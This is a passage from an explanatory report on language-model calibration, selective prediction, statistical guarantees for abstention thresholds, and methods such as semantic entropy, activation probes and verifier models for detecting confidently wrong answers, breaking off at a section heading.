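Evidence is mixed on whether more capable chat models are better calibrated. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its answer to a medical exam question a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability. But Plaut and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error across the 14 chat models they tested, most of which were overconfident.

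### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements show that the same model can be well calibrated on some easy or narrow tasks and strongly overconfident on hard questions. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) asked nine models for an answer and a confidence score. On the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, GPT-4o was right 90% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 7 points. On SimpleQA, which has short, deliberately difficult factual questions, it was right 35% of the time, and its ECE rose to 45 points because its confidence fell far less than its accuracy. *GRACE* (2025) compared models with people on quiz questions that reveal their clues one at a time, and found that the best human teams were more accurate and better calibrated than the models.

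Stated probabilities can be very well calibrated, however. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) had two leading language models read the same police reports of road crashes and estimate the probability that certain facts were true. One had a calibration error of 0.3 points. The other overestimated how common the facts were, and its error was roughly ten times as large.

Humanity's Last Exam is a much harder test, with 2,500 expert-level questions from dozens of subjects. When it came out in January 2025, Phan, Gatti and colleagues reported calibration errors above 70 points for every model they tested (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). They used the version of the measure that squares the gaps. Errors have since fallen. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in autumn 2026, the most accurate model got 54.8% right with a calibration error of 39, and the runner-up got 46.5% right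 with an error of 20.

Part of that fall comes from higher accuracy rather than better calibration. A model that gave 100% confidence to every answer would have a calibration error of about 100 minus its accuracy, so its error would fall as its accuracy rose. The last column of the table shows 100 minus accuracy for some other models on the leaderboard.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
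|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 4.4% | 80 | 96 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did barely better than a model that was always certain, and the most accurate model on the leaderboard did only 6 points better. The second most accurate model did about 34 points better, so a model can be highly accurate on these questions without being so overconfident.

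The way the exam's questions were selected makes models look more overconfident than they are on ordinary questions. The organisers accepted a question for review only if several leading models had failed it (or, for multiple choice, had done no better than chance). A model will look overconfident on a set of questions chosen because it got them wrong, even if it is perfectly calibrated in general. The effect is probably weaker for newer models, which played no part in choosing the questions.

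Some of the official answers were also wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised the exam, and on the revised version Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40% to 48% while its calibration error fell from 56 to 49. On the questions that needed revision, the error fell from 74 to 45. Correcting the exam removed some of the apparent overconfidence, but an overall error of 49 is still close to that of a model that is always certain and is right 48% of the time.

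### Calibrated on average but not for everyone

A model can be perfectly calibrated across all its answers and still be seriously overconfident on one group of questions. Suppose a health chatbot gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence and 800 are right. If 100 of the 1,000 answers are about asthma and only 45 of those are right, then 755 of the other 900 are right. Accuracy is 45% on asthma and about 84% on everything else. The ECE is zero, but a patient who trusts the 80% confidence in an answer about asthma is badly misled.

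Chhikara found uneven calibration, with failures that persisted on questions about people. Temperature scaling alone cannot fix this kind of problem. If an answer about asthma and an answer about a sore throat have the same logits, they will have the same confidence at any temperature.

Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list as well as overall. For each group, the share of correct answers at each confidence level must be within a small tolerance of that level. The groups can overlap, so a list might include asthma patients, people over 65, and asthma patients over 65.

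One way to achieve it is to find a group and a confidence level where the gap is too large, change those scores to match the group's accuracy, and repeat. In the example, changing the 100 asthma scores from 80% to 45% lowers the Brier score by 0.1 × 0.35², or about 0.012. Each correction lowers the Brier score, which cannot go below zero, so the process eventually ends if it ignores very small groups and very small gaps.

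Very small groups have too few answers to measure their accuracy reliably. If only ten of the 1,000 answers were about asthma in people over 65, a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. A longer list of groups therefore needs many more marked answers. Multicalibration also doesn't cover groups that are not on the list, so the chatbot could meet the standard for every age group and still be badly overconfident about asthma.

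## Does good calibration tell a model which answers to withhold?

To choose which answers to withhold, a model needs confidence scores that rank its right answers above its wrong ones. Even perfectly calibrated scores can fail to do this.

### Two ways to score ten answers

The earlier health chatbot got seven answers out of ten right and gave every answer 70% confidence. Those scores were perfectly calibrated, but they couldn't be used to pick out the three errors. Now suppose it gives the seven right answers 60% and the three wrong ones 55%. All the answers at 60% are right, so their confidence is 40 points too low, and all those at 55% are wrong, so theirs is 55 points too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 55 = 44.5 points, which is very poor. But with a threshold of 58%, the chatbot would give all seven right answers and withhold all three errors.

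The two sets of scores have similar Brier scores, 0.210 and 0.203, because the Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking. Researchers measure ranking alone with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The flat scores have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, and the 60% and 55% scores have an AUROC of 1. The calibrated scores in the earlier example, which gave five answers 80% and the other five 60%, have an AUROC of 0.62.

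*CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE to detect uninformative scores like the flat ones. Confidence can also separate right answers from wrong ones well despite a high ECE, as *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found in open language models. Improving calibration can even make selective prediction worse. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), a training method that rewards calibration had this effect on all three models tested, compared with their base models.

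### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. The table shows points on the curve for three sets of scores, assuming that the chatbot picks at random among answers with equal confidence.

| Coverage | Risk with flat scores (70%) | Risk with calibrated scores (80% or 60%) | Risk with perfect ranking (60% or 55%) |
|---|---|---|---|
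| 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| 70% | 30% | 25.7% | 0% |
| 80% | 30% | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 30% | 28.9% | 22.2% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Average over 10%, 20%, … 100% | 30% | 23.5% | 6.5% |

The last row is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. Lower is better.

A model that makes any errors has an AURC above zero, even if it ranks its answers perfectly. If its accuracy is a, a perfect ranking lets it give only right answers until coverage reaches a, and every answer after that is wrong. The best possible accuracy at coverage c is therefore the smaller of 1 and a/c. For example, a model with 70% accuracy can reach at most 87.5% accuracy at 80% coverage.

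For a large number of answers, the area under this best curve is 1 − a + a ln a, where ln is the natural logarithm. Subtracting this area from the model's AURC gives the excess AURC, which is the average distance between the model's curve and the best one. The excess still depends partly on accuracy, because a useless ranking adds more risk when there are more errors to misplace. A random order has an AURC of 1 − a, so its excess is −a ln a, which is 5 points for a model that is 95% accurate and 31 points for one that is 60% accurate.

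*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports measured curves for a Qwen model. The best possible values below follow from the model's accuracy.

| Questions | Risk at 100% coverage | At 60% | At 20% | AURC | Best possible AURC | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.9% | 30.8% | 9.8% | 24.9% | 11.5% | 13.4 |
| Arabic | 57.0% | 49.3% | 35.4% | 44.0% | 20.7% | 23.3 |

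In English, withholding the least confident 80% of answers cuts the error rate by more than three quarters. In Arabic, more than a third of the most confident answers are still wrong. Compared with a random order, the model's ranking removes about 59% of the excess in English and 36% in Arabic. The two tests contain different questions, so language may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Why models fall short of the best curve

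Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the gap between a model and its best curve to five sources:

1. **Noise.** The input does not settle the right answer, so even an ideal classifier would sometimes be wrong.
2. **A limited model.** The model gets cases wrong that an ideal classifier would get right.
3. **Ranking error.** The model accepts cases it is likely to get wrong ahead of cases it is likely to get right.
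4. **Chance.** A test with few cases gives an imprecise measurement. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.
5. **Practical faults.** Training stops short of the best solution, or distribution shift makes the scores less informative.

They derive an upper bound on the gap at any coverage, which is the sum of five terms, one for each source. The terms overlap, so they work better as a checklist than as shares of the gap. The formula for the second term is also flawed, because it gives zero for a yes-or-no classifier that always answers yes. Suppose yes is right in 30% of cases and nothing in the input shows which. At 30% coverage the gap is 70 points, but in a large test with no practical faults the five terms add up to only 30, so the bound fails.

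The first step of their proof gives a split that is exact. Imagine an ideal order, which ranks cases by the true chance that the model's answer is right given the input. The gap is then the sum of two parts:

gap = (best curve − accuracy with the ideal order) + (accuracy with the ideal order − actual accuracy)

Suppose a triage model handles 100 cases. It is right on 90% of the 50 clear cases and 50% of the 50 unclear ones, and nothing in the records shows which answers within either group are wrong. It gets 70 cases right in total, so the best curve is at 100% at 50% coverage. The ideal order puts the clear cases first and reaches 90%. If ranking by the model's confidence instead puts 30 clear cases and 20 unclear ones in the top half, 37 of those 50 answers are right, or 74%. That is 26 points below the best curve, of which 10 are points that no ranking could remove and 16 are ranking error.

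When every question has a definite right answer, as in a quiz, the first part of the gap disappears. Each answer's true chance of being right is then either 0 or 1, so the ideal order reaches the best curve. Apart from measurement noise, the whole gap comes from ranking.

Rabanser and Papernot found smaller gaps for larger models. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the excess AURC was 10.7 points for Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and 8.2 points for the 12-billion version. But the larger model was also more accurate, at 74.5% against 59.6%. As a share of the excess that a random order would give, the two results were about the same, at 35% for the smaller model and 37% for the larger. The larger model's gap seems to be smaller because it made fewer errors, rather than because it was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

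### Rescaling the scores rarely helps

Most calibration methods adjust confidence scores without changing their order. A model that gives only the 80% of answers it is most confident in therefore gives the same answers before and after the adjustment. Its ECE may drop to almost zero while its AUROC and AURC don't change.

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 16 African languages. For each language, Grimbly calculated the share of questions a model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, before its error rate exceeded its error rate in English. The average share was 7.6%. Grimbly then recalibrated the confidence scores for each language with Platt scaling, which fits a rising S-shaped curve from old scores to new ones. The ECE fell from 43 points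 to about 5, but the share of questions the models could answer without exceeding their English error rate barely changed, at 7.5%. If the scores had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, that share would have been 50.8%.

Poor ranking in the African languages may partly reflect harder questions. AUROC was 0.60 in those languages and 0.82 in English, but only 0.54 on the hardest tenth of the English questions. Whatever the cause, a user who saw only the ECE after recalibration would think the problem was solved.

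Some calibration corrections make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in a range with a single value, such as the accuracy of the answers in that range. Those answers then have the same score, so the choice of which ones to withhold is random. Rabanser and Papernot therefore advise against using histogram binning for selective prediction.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T. This preserves the order of the cases by confidence when there are two categories, because confidence then depends only on the distance between the two logits, but it can change the order when there are three or more. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of one case with logits of −2, −3 and −3 and another with logits of 0, −0.1 and −3.

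| Temperature | Confidence in the first case | Confidence in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.6% | 51.2% |
| 3 | 41.1% | 42.8% |

In the first case, a higher temperature makes both of the other categories much more probable. In the second case, one of the other categories was already almost as probable as the top one, so its probability could not rise much further.

Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two cases have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That argument is weak, because cases that swap stay in their new order at every temperature beyond the crossing point. Their measurements are better evidence. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which includes this research, gives results for three networks that sort small photographs into 100 categories. All figures are in percentage points.

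| Method | Small network: ECE | Excess AURC | ResNet-18: ECE | Excess AURC | WideResNet-50: ECE | Excess AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 14.2 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.8 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Self-adaptive training | 11.6 | 8.1 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Ensemble of five | 1.9 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

On the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all the calibration error but barely changed the excess AURC. Self-adaptive training, which changes the labels of uncertain images during training, had an ECE more than ten times that of temperature scaling but ranked the answers slightly better.

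The ensemble, which averages the probabilities of five networks trained from different random starting values, did best. When the five disagree about an image, the average confidence falls, even if each network was sure of its own answer. The ranking of answers by confidence therefore changes to reflect this disagreement. But the ensemble takes about five times as much computing as a single network, and on the small network it closed only about a quarter of the gap.

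Rescaling can also improve the ranking if it treats groups of cases differently. The ten-answer chatbot gave only two answers on asthma, and both were among its three errors. Calibrating its flat 70% scores separately for asthma and for everything else would change them to 0% and 87.5%. Withholding the two asthma answers would then leave one error in eight. Multicalibration, which requires calibration within many groups, can therefore help with ranking when ordinary calibration does not.

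Ranking, like calibration, can fail under distribution shift. Rabanser and Papernot added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to photographs in ten categories. Rabanser reports that excess AURC rose from about 0.4 points on clean images to 10.6 points on the most heavily corrupted ones. Some of that rise comes from lower accuracy, but excess AURC also grew on cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied none of the training data. Withholding low-confidence answers therefore protects users less in unfamiliar conditions, where they most need protection.

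### The worst-calibrated model can be the best at deferring

Calibration and ranking moved in opposite directions in a family of Chinese-language models from October 2026. In *Chinese Decision*, Yan and Guo (2026) trained models of three sizes to choose among lettered options and tested them on more than 300,000 decisions in general, medical, legal and financial subjects.

| Parameters | ECE (points) | Accuracy at 100% coverage | At 80% | At 50% | AURC | Excess AURC (points) |
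|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 0.27 | 83.1% | 92.5% | 99.3% | 3.40% | 1.89 |
| 2 billion | 0.64 | 84.1% | 93.2% | 99.5% | 3.08% | 1.75 |
| 4 billion | 1.00 | 86.0% | 94.7% | 99.6% | 2.52% | 1.48 |

The largest model has the highest ECE, but it is the best choice for passing the least confident cases to a person. If a person takes a fifth of the decisions, about 5% of the model's remaining answers are wrong, compared with 7.5% for the smallest model. Most of this advantage comes from higher accuracy. The largest model's ranking is only a little better, with an excess AURC of 11.4% relative to a random order, compared with 12.3% for the smallest model.

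The overall ECE also understates the smallest model's calibration errors. The model is overconfident on general questions and underconfident on medical and financial ones, and these errors partly cancel when Yan and Guo put all the answers in the same bins. Within individual subjects, its ECE is between 1.1 and 4.0 points. The largest model is better calibrated than the smallest in medicine, law and finance, and worse only on general questions. Someone who chose the smallest model for its low overall ECE would get lower accuracy, slightly worse ranking of answers and, in three of the four subjects, worse calibration.

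### What calibration is still needed for

Ranking shows which answers to give first, but not when to start withholding them. Chow's rule sets that point by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of withholding one, but it needs calibrated probabilities. With a threshold of 75%, the chatbot with scores of 60% and 55% would withhold all ten answers, even though it ranks them perfectly. If its scores were 99% and 95%, it would give all ten.

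Someone with enough answers marked right or wrong can avoid this problem by measuring the error rate at several confidence thresholds and picking one. But that threshold suits only one balance between the harm of giving a wrong answer and the harm of withholding a right one. A chatbot that answers questions about both sore throats and drug doses needs a higher threshold for doses, and calibrated confidence can be compared with either threshold.

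Comparing confidence across models also requires calibration. Suppose a clinic sends each question to two chatbots and uses the answer with the higher confidence. The first is right 70% of the time when it gives 90% confidence, and the second is right 80% of the time when it gives 80%. The clinic would choose the first chatbot's answer when it should usually choose the second's, even if each chatbot ranks its own answers well. The same problem arises across groups of users. Grimbly cites research in which English requests passed a single confidence threshold more often than requests in other languages.

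Calibration can also expose dishonest abstention. Rabanser describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly refusing them. It trains its model to be less confident about them, without changing its predictions, and then sends them through a long review because their cases are "uncertain". An auditor whose test cases include such applicants could notice that the model is right about them far more often than its confidence suggests.

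### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that let through few errors in a test may have done so by luck. Confidence-interval methods allow for this by using the highest error rate that is still plausible, instead of the rate observed in the test. *COIN* (2025) uses this approach, and so do Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. In outline, the method works like this:

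1. Run the model on questions with known answers, mark each response right or wrong, and record its confidence.
2. Choose a list of possible thresholds before looking at the marks.
3. At each threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. Use the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the upper bound at or below the target. If no threshold does so, report that the target is out of reach.

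The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, because the method uses them only to order the answers.

Suppose a threshold accepts 300 test answers and all of them are right. If the true error rate among accepted answers were r, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when r is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. Any higher error rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time, so the test gives an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate with 95% confidence. If three of the 300 answers had been wrong, the observed rate would be 1% but the upper bound would be about 2.6%.

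This calculation is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which uses the exact probabilities for a count of errors. Dong and Shinnou also test a simpler bound based on Hoeffding's inequality:

upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of accepted answers and δ is the chance of failure that the user will tolerate, here 5%. With 300 answers and no errors, it gives 7.1%. Getting down to 1% would take about 15,000 error-free answers.

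Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. Dong and Shinnou's theorem compensates by dividing δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each must pass at 0.25% instead of 5%, so 300 error-free answers would bound the error rate at only about 2%, and a bound of 1% would take about 600. In their experiments, however, they allow the full δ at every threshold and take the thresholds from the marked answers themselves. They justify this by a method that tests thresholds in a fixed order, but that method must stop at the first failure, and their algorithm continues. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover their results.

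The results are still mostly reassuring. Dong and Shinnou chose the threshold on a random half of each question set and tested it on the other half, repeating this with new random splits 100 times. They measured confidence by how much ten sampled responses differed in meaning. On a common-sense test, Llama 3.1 8B was wrong 27.1% of the time when it answered every question. With a target error rate of 10% and the Clopper-Pearson bound, it answered 60.8% of the questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 39.1% and got 4.1% of those wrong.

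For Vicuna-7B, an older model that was wrong 41% of the time, the procedure found no threshold that met the 5% target in any of the 100 trials. For a larger version, it returned a threshold in 14 trials, but the average error rate in those trials was 5.5%, above the target. When a threshold passes only occasionally, it is likely to have passed by luck. The guarantee limits how often the procedure returns a bad threshold across all trials, including those in which it returns none, so most of the thresholds it does return could still be bad.

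Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. It usually produces a set of possible answers, large enough to include the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. (Papers on conformal prediction call that share "coverage", but in this report coverage means the share of cases that a model answers.) When a model is unsure, the set may contain nearly every option and be of little use. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) therefore has the model abstain on its least confident cases first, and builds sets only for the rest.

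The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the test cases and the new case must be equally likely in any order. Selecting cases can break this when the acceptance threshold comes only from the test cases, because the new case is then treated differently from the others. Xu and colleagues solve this by calculating the threshold from the test cases and the new case together. The calculation uses the new case's confidence but doesn't need its right answer, and it has to be repeated for every new case. A faster version reuses the same threshold but has a somewhat weaker guarantee.

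A conformal guarantee can also need fewer cases. The method counts the new case as a possible error, so zero errors in 99 accepted test cases counts as one error in 100, which meets a 1% target. However, this guarantee applies on average over many repetitions of the whole process. The confidence-interval method needs about 300 cases because it limits the chance that the particular threshold in use has an error rate above the target.

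### What a guarantee can hide

Each guarantee covers only the errors that the marking catches. On open-ended trivia questions, Dong and Shinnou counted a response as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer. A sentence with one wrong name or date can be very similar to the right one, so this marking could miss the error.

The guarantees also assume that future cases resemble the test cases. A clinic that chooses its threshold using summer patients has no guarantee for the winter, when more patients have breathing problems.

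Even when the data don't shift, a tool with an error rate of 1% among accepted answers can have a rate of 10% in one group. Suppose a tenth of the accepted answers are about asthma, 10% of those are wrong, and every other answer is right. The overall error rate is 1%, so the tool meets its target, but the rate for asthma patients is ten times as high. If asthma later makes up half of the accepted answers, the overall rate rises to 5%, even though the model has not become less accurate on any kind of case.

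A test with no errors does little to rule this out. Of 300 accepted answers, only about 30 would be about asthma, and 30 error-free answers put an upper bound of 9.5% on the error rate. Lowering that bound to 1% would require about 300 accepted answers about asthma, all error-free, or about 3,000 accepted answers overall if the clinic doesn't seek out asthma cases. The clinic would need about 300 more for each additional group it wants to protect equally well, unless the groups overlap.

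## How can errors be detected when the model is confident?

A confidence threshold filters out only the errors a model makes with low confidence. Detecting high-confidence errors requires a signal other than the model's confidence.

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, asked four small language models short factual questions, three times each. Asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, a model answered "baseball" every time, though he plays football. Asked who composed *The Mission* (Ennio Morricone), a model answered "various", then James Horner, then The Doors. A user who saw all three answers would have reason to doubt those about the composer, but not those about Noto. In 16% to 77% of the errors, depending on the model and the question set, at least two of the three wrong answers agreed.

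*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test, counting an error as self-consistent only if 15 further answers all meant the same as the original. On science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between answers than smaller models did, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

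Some of these errors come from false statements or misleading associations in the training data. But *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that models can also be wrong with high certainty when they have the correct knowledge. Token probabilities may not help detect these confident errors. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that token probabilities separated false responses from true ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 (0.5 is chance) on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

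### Sampling several answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how much a model's answers disagree in meaning. The method needs only the question and access to the model:

1. Ask the question ten times, with enough randomness in the choice of words for the answers to differ.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together as answers to a question about the capital of France. A language model makes these comparisons.
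3. Calculate p, the share of the answers that fall in each group.
4. Add up −p ln p over all the groups. The result is the semantic entropy.

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. If seven share one meaning, two share another and one has a third, the entropy is 0.80. Ten answers with different meanings give 2.30. A fuller version of the calculation weights each answer by its token probabilities. A system can withhold answers to questions with high entropy.

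This method requires generating ten extra answers per question and comparing them. If each new answer is compared with one member of every existing group, there are 9 pairs to compare when all ten answers agree and 45 when none do. Each pair needs a check in both directions.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning and 0.70 for P(True). The method also raises false alarms. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method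 counted these as different meanings.

Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not help with systematic errors. Tan and colleagues found that it had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for consistent errors, so it often ranked consistent errors as safer than correct answers.

Part of that result is true by definition, because Tan and colleagues picked out errors on which repeated answers agreed and then tested a detector that relies on disagreement. Darshan and colleagues tried to remove this circularity by keeping the same two groups of errors but measuring how much the full responses differed in wording and meaning, instead of comparing the extracted answers. The difference in AUROC between repeated and varying errors shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29, but it remained in all 12 combinations of model and question set. These measures still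 compare repeated responses, so they are not fully independent of how the errors were grouped.

Rewording a question may expose errors that repeating it does not. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) tests whether a model has a piece of knowledge by checking whether any rephrasing, instruction or sampling setting leads it to the right answer. If one does, answers to reworded questions will disagree. If the model has learned only the false answer, its answers will probably all be wrong in the same way.

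### Reading the model's internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The simplest kind multiplies each activation in one layer by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is wrong. Researchers need many answers already marked right or wrong to fit the weights. Running the probe then takes almost no extra computation, because the model produces the activations anyway. But it requires access to the activations, which most users of commercial chatbots don't have.

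Activations may show that a model is recalling something without showing whether what it recalls is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". This wrong answer comes from a strong association between Obama and Chicago, and the model also uses that kind of association to produce right answers.

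Cheang and colleagues identified errors based on association by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt. They classed an error as association-based if this changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average right answer. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, probes distinguished these errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for other errors.

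The errors that probes miss are more common on familiar subjects. These errors, which are based on association, made up 14% of all responses about the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, compared with 1% for the least viewed. As a share of wrong responses, they made up about 29% and 1%. A subject's popularity is therefore a poor reason to trust an answer, and users may be less likely to check answers about famous people.

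Tan and colleagues got better results from probes, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on consistent errors. They defined the difficult errors differently, so the two results don't contradict each other. But when they trained a probe on trivia questions and tested it on science questions, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.69 and 0.79. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports a steeper fall, to almost random performance. In the *PARALLAX* re-test, two methods that read internal states consistently beat chance, and five others scored close to it. Anyone who uses a probe should therefore first test it on the kind of question they will use it for.

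A newer approach is to disturb the model and measure how it responds. In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) suggest that false answers are more fragile than facts because a model learns facts from many contexts but memorises false answers from few. They add random noise to the numbers that represent the question and measure how much the gradient changes. The gradient is the direction in which training would adjust the model to make its answer more likely. They report that this detects confident errors better than methods based on entropy or on the model's undisturbed internal states.

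The mathematical argument for the method is weaker than that result. It assumes that the gradient is zero before the noise is added, but the method calculates its score by multiplying by the size of that gradient, so every answer would score zero under this assumption. Other researchers will have to test the method to establish whether it works.

### Combining disagreement with a probe

Semantic entropy and probes use different information, so one may catch errors that the other misses. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues tested a combination of the two in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (March 2026), using four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They took 1,000 questions from each of three sets, one on general trivia and two on biology and medicine, and kept 150 from each for the final test.

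Semantic entropy was calculated from ten samples per question. A probe read the model's activations just before the answer began and predicted whether the answer would be right. A formula with two fitted weights combined the two scores.

Entropy fails to detect errors in what is called the "confidently wrong" regime. On the trivia questions, many of the Qwen model's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of zero. The probe still gave these answers different scores, and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. The table shows each method's AUROC on the trivia set.

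| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

The combination helped Qwen and Gemma, but semantic entropy alone did better for Llama and Ministral. Across the 12 pairs of model and question set, the combination had the higher AUROC in five, had the lower excess AURC in seven, and kept the error rate closer to the chosen target in five. With only 150 test questions per pair, many of these differences could be due to chance.

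Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining a probe with entropy generally improves on entropy alone. Their averages support this best for the entropy measures that don't need repeated sampling. For someone already drawing ten samples, adding a probe is worth trying on a model like Qwen, but it may make the results worse on another model.

### Asking a second model

Two models often make different consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters consistently got wrong. They therefore passed each question and answer through a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and averaged its score with the original probe's. This raised the AUROC on consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

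The size of the second model seems to matter. For one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.83. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.87 by itself, and adding the original probe barely raised it. A probe on a 3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the original, though the two together did slightly better than either alone.

This method requires one extra pass through the second model, which doesn't have to generate any text. It requires access to the second model's internals but not the first's. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses the same arrangement for answers based on retrieved documents.

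A second model can also question the first in words. In May 2026, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested a procedure with a "prover" that defends an answer and a "verifier" that challenges it:

1. The prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five claims that can be checked separately.
2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it, or questions its weakest claim.
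3. The prover defends that claim, and may change its answer. The exchange ends after at most 12 turns by the verifier.
4. The system gives the answer only if the verifier accepted it and the prover never changed it.

The experiment used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. The table compares the method with alternatives that use the same prover.

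| Method | Coverage | Accuracy of answers given | Accuracy of the rest | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | about 3 |
| Verifier that must challenge at least once | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% | about 6 |
| Prover checks itself in one response | 63% | 83.9% | 70.3% | 1 |
| All of eight sampled answers agree | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 8 |

Sampling eight answers gave higher accuracy than either version with a verifier, and higher coverage than the stricter one, but the verifier catches different errors. The eight samples agreed on 142 questions and were wrong on 12, and the stricter verifier did not accept 8 of those 12 answers. Requiring both unanimous samples and the verifier's acceptance left 107 answers with 4 errors, which reduced the selective risk from 8.5% to 3.7% and coverage from 72% to 54%.

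A verifier can spot an invalid step without being an expert in the subject, but it needs to know the subject to spot a false fact. When Haiku verified Sonnet's answers to 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the answers it accepted were right less often (15.2%) than the rest (about 22%). In a stronger pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 52% of GPT-5.5's answers, and 59% of those were right, compared with 31% of the rest.

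Sedoc and colleagues detect this collapse by comparing the accuracy of accepted answers with that of other answers. This requires an answer key, although they describe the collapse as a warning sign that doesn't need one. A user without an answer key would see only that the verifier had accepted an answer.

If two models have learned the same falsehood, neither can correct the other. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) argues that comparison with outside evidence is the most direct way to detect wrong knowledge. Oumi's checker, described earlier, compares a text with the sources it cites. Such checks take more work because someone has to find the documents, and they miss errors that the documents also contain.

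### How many alarms are false

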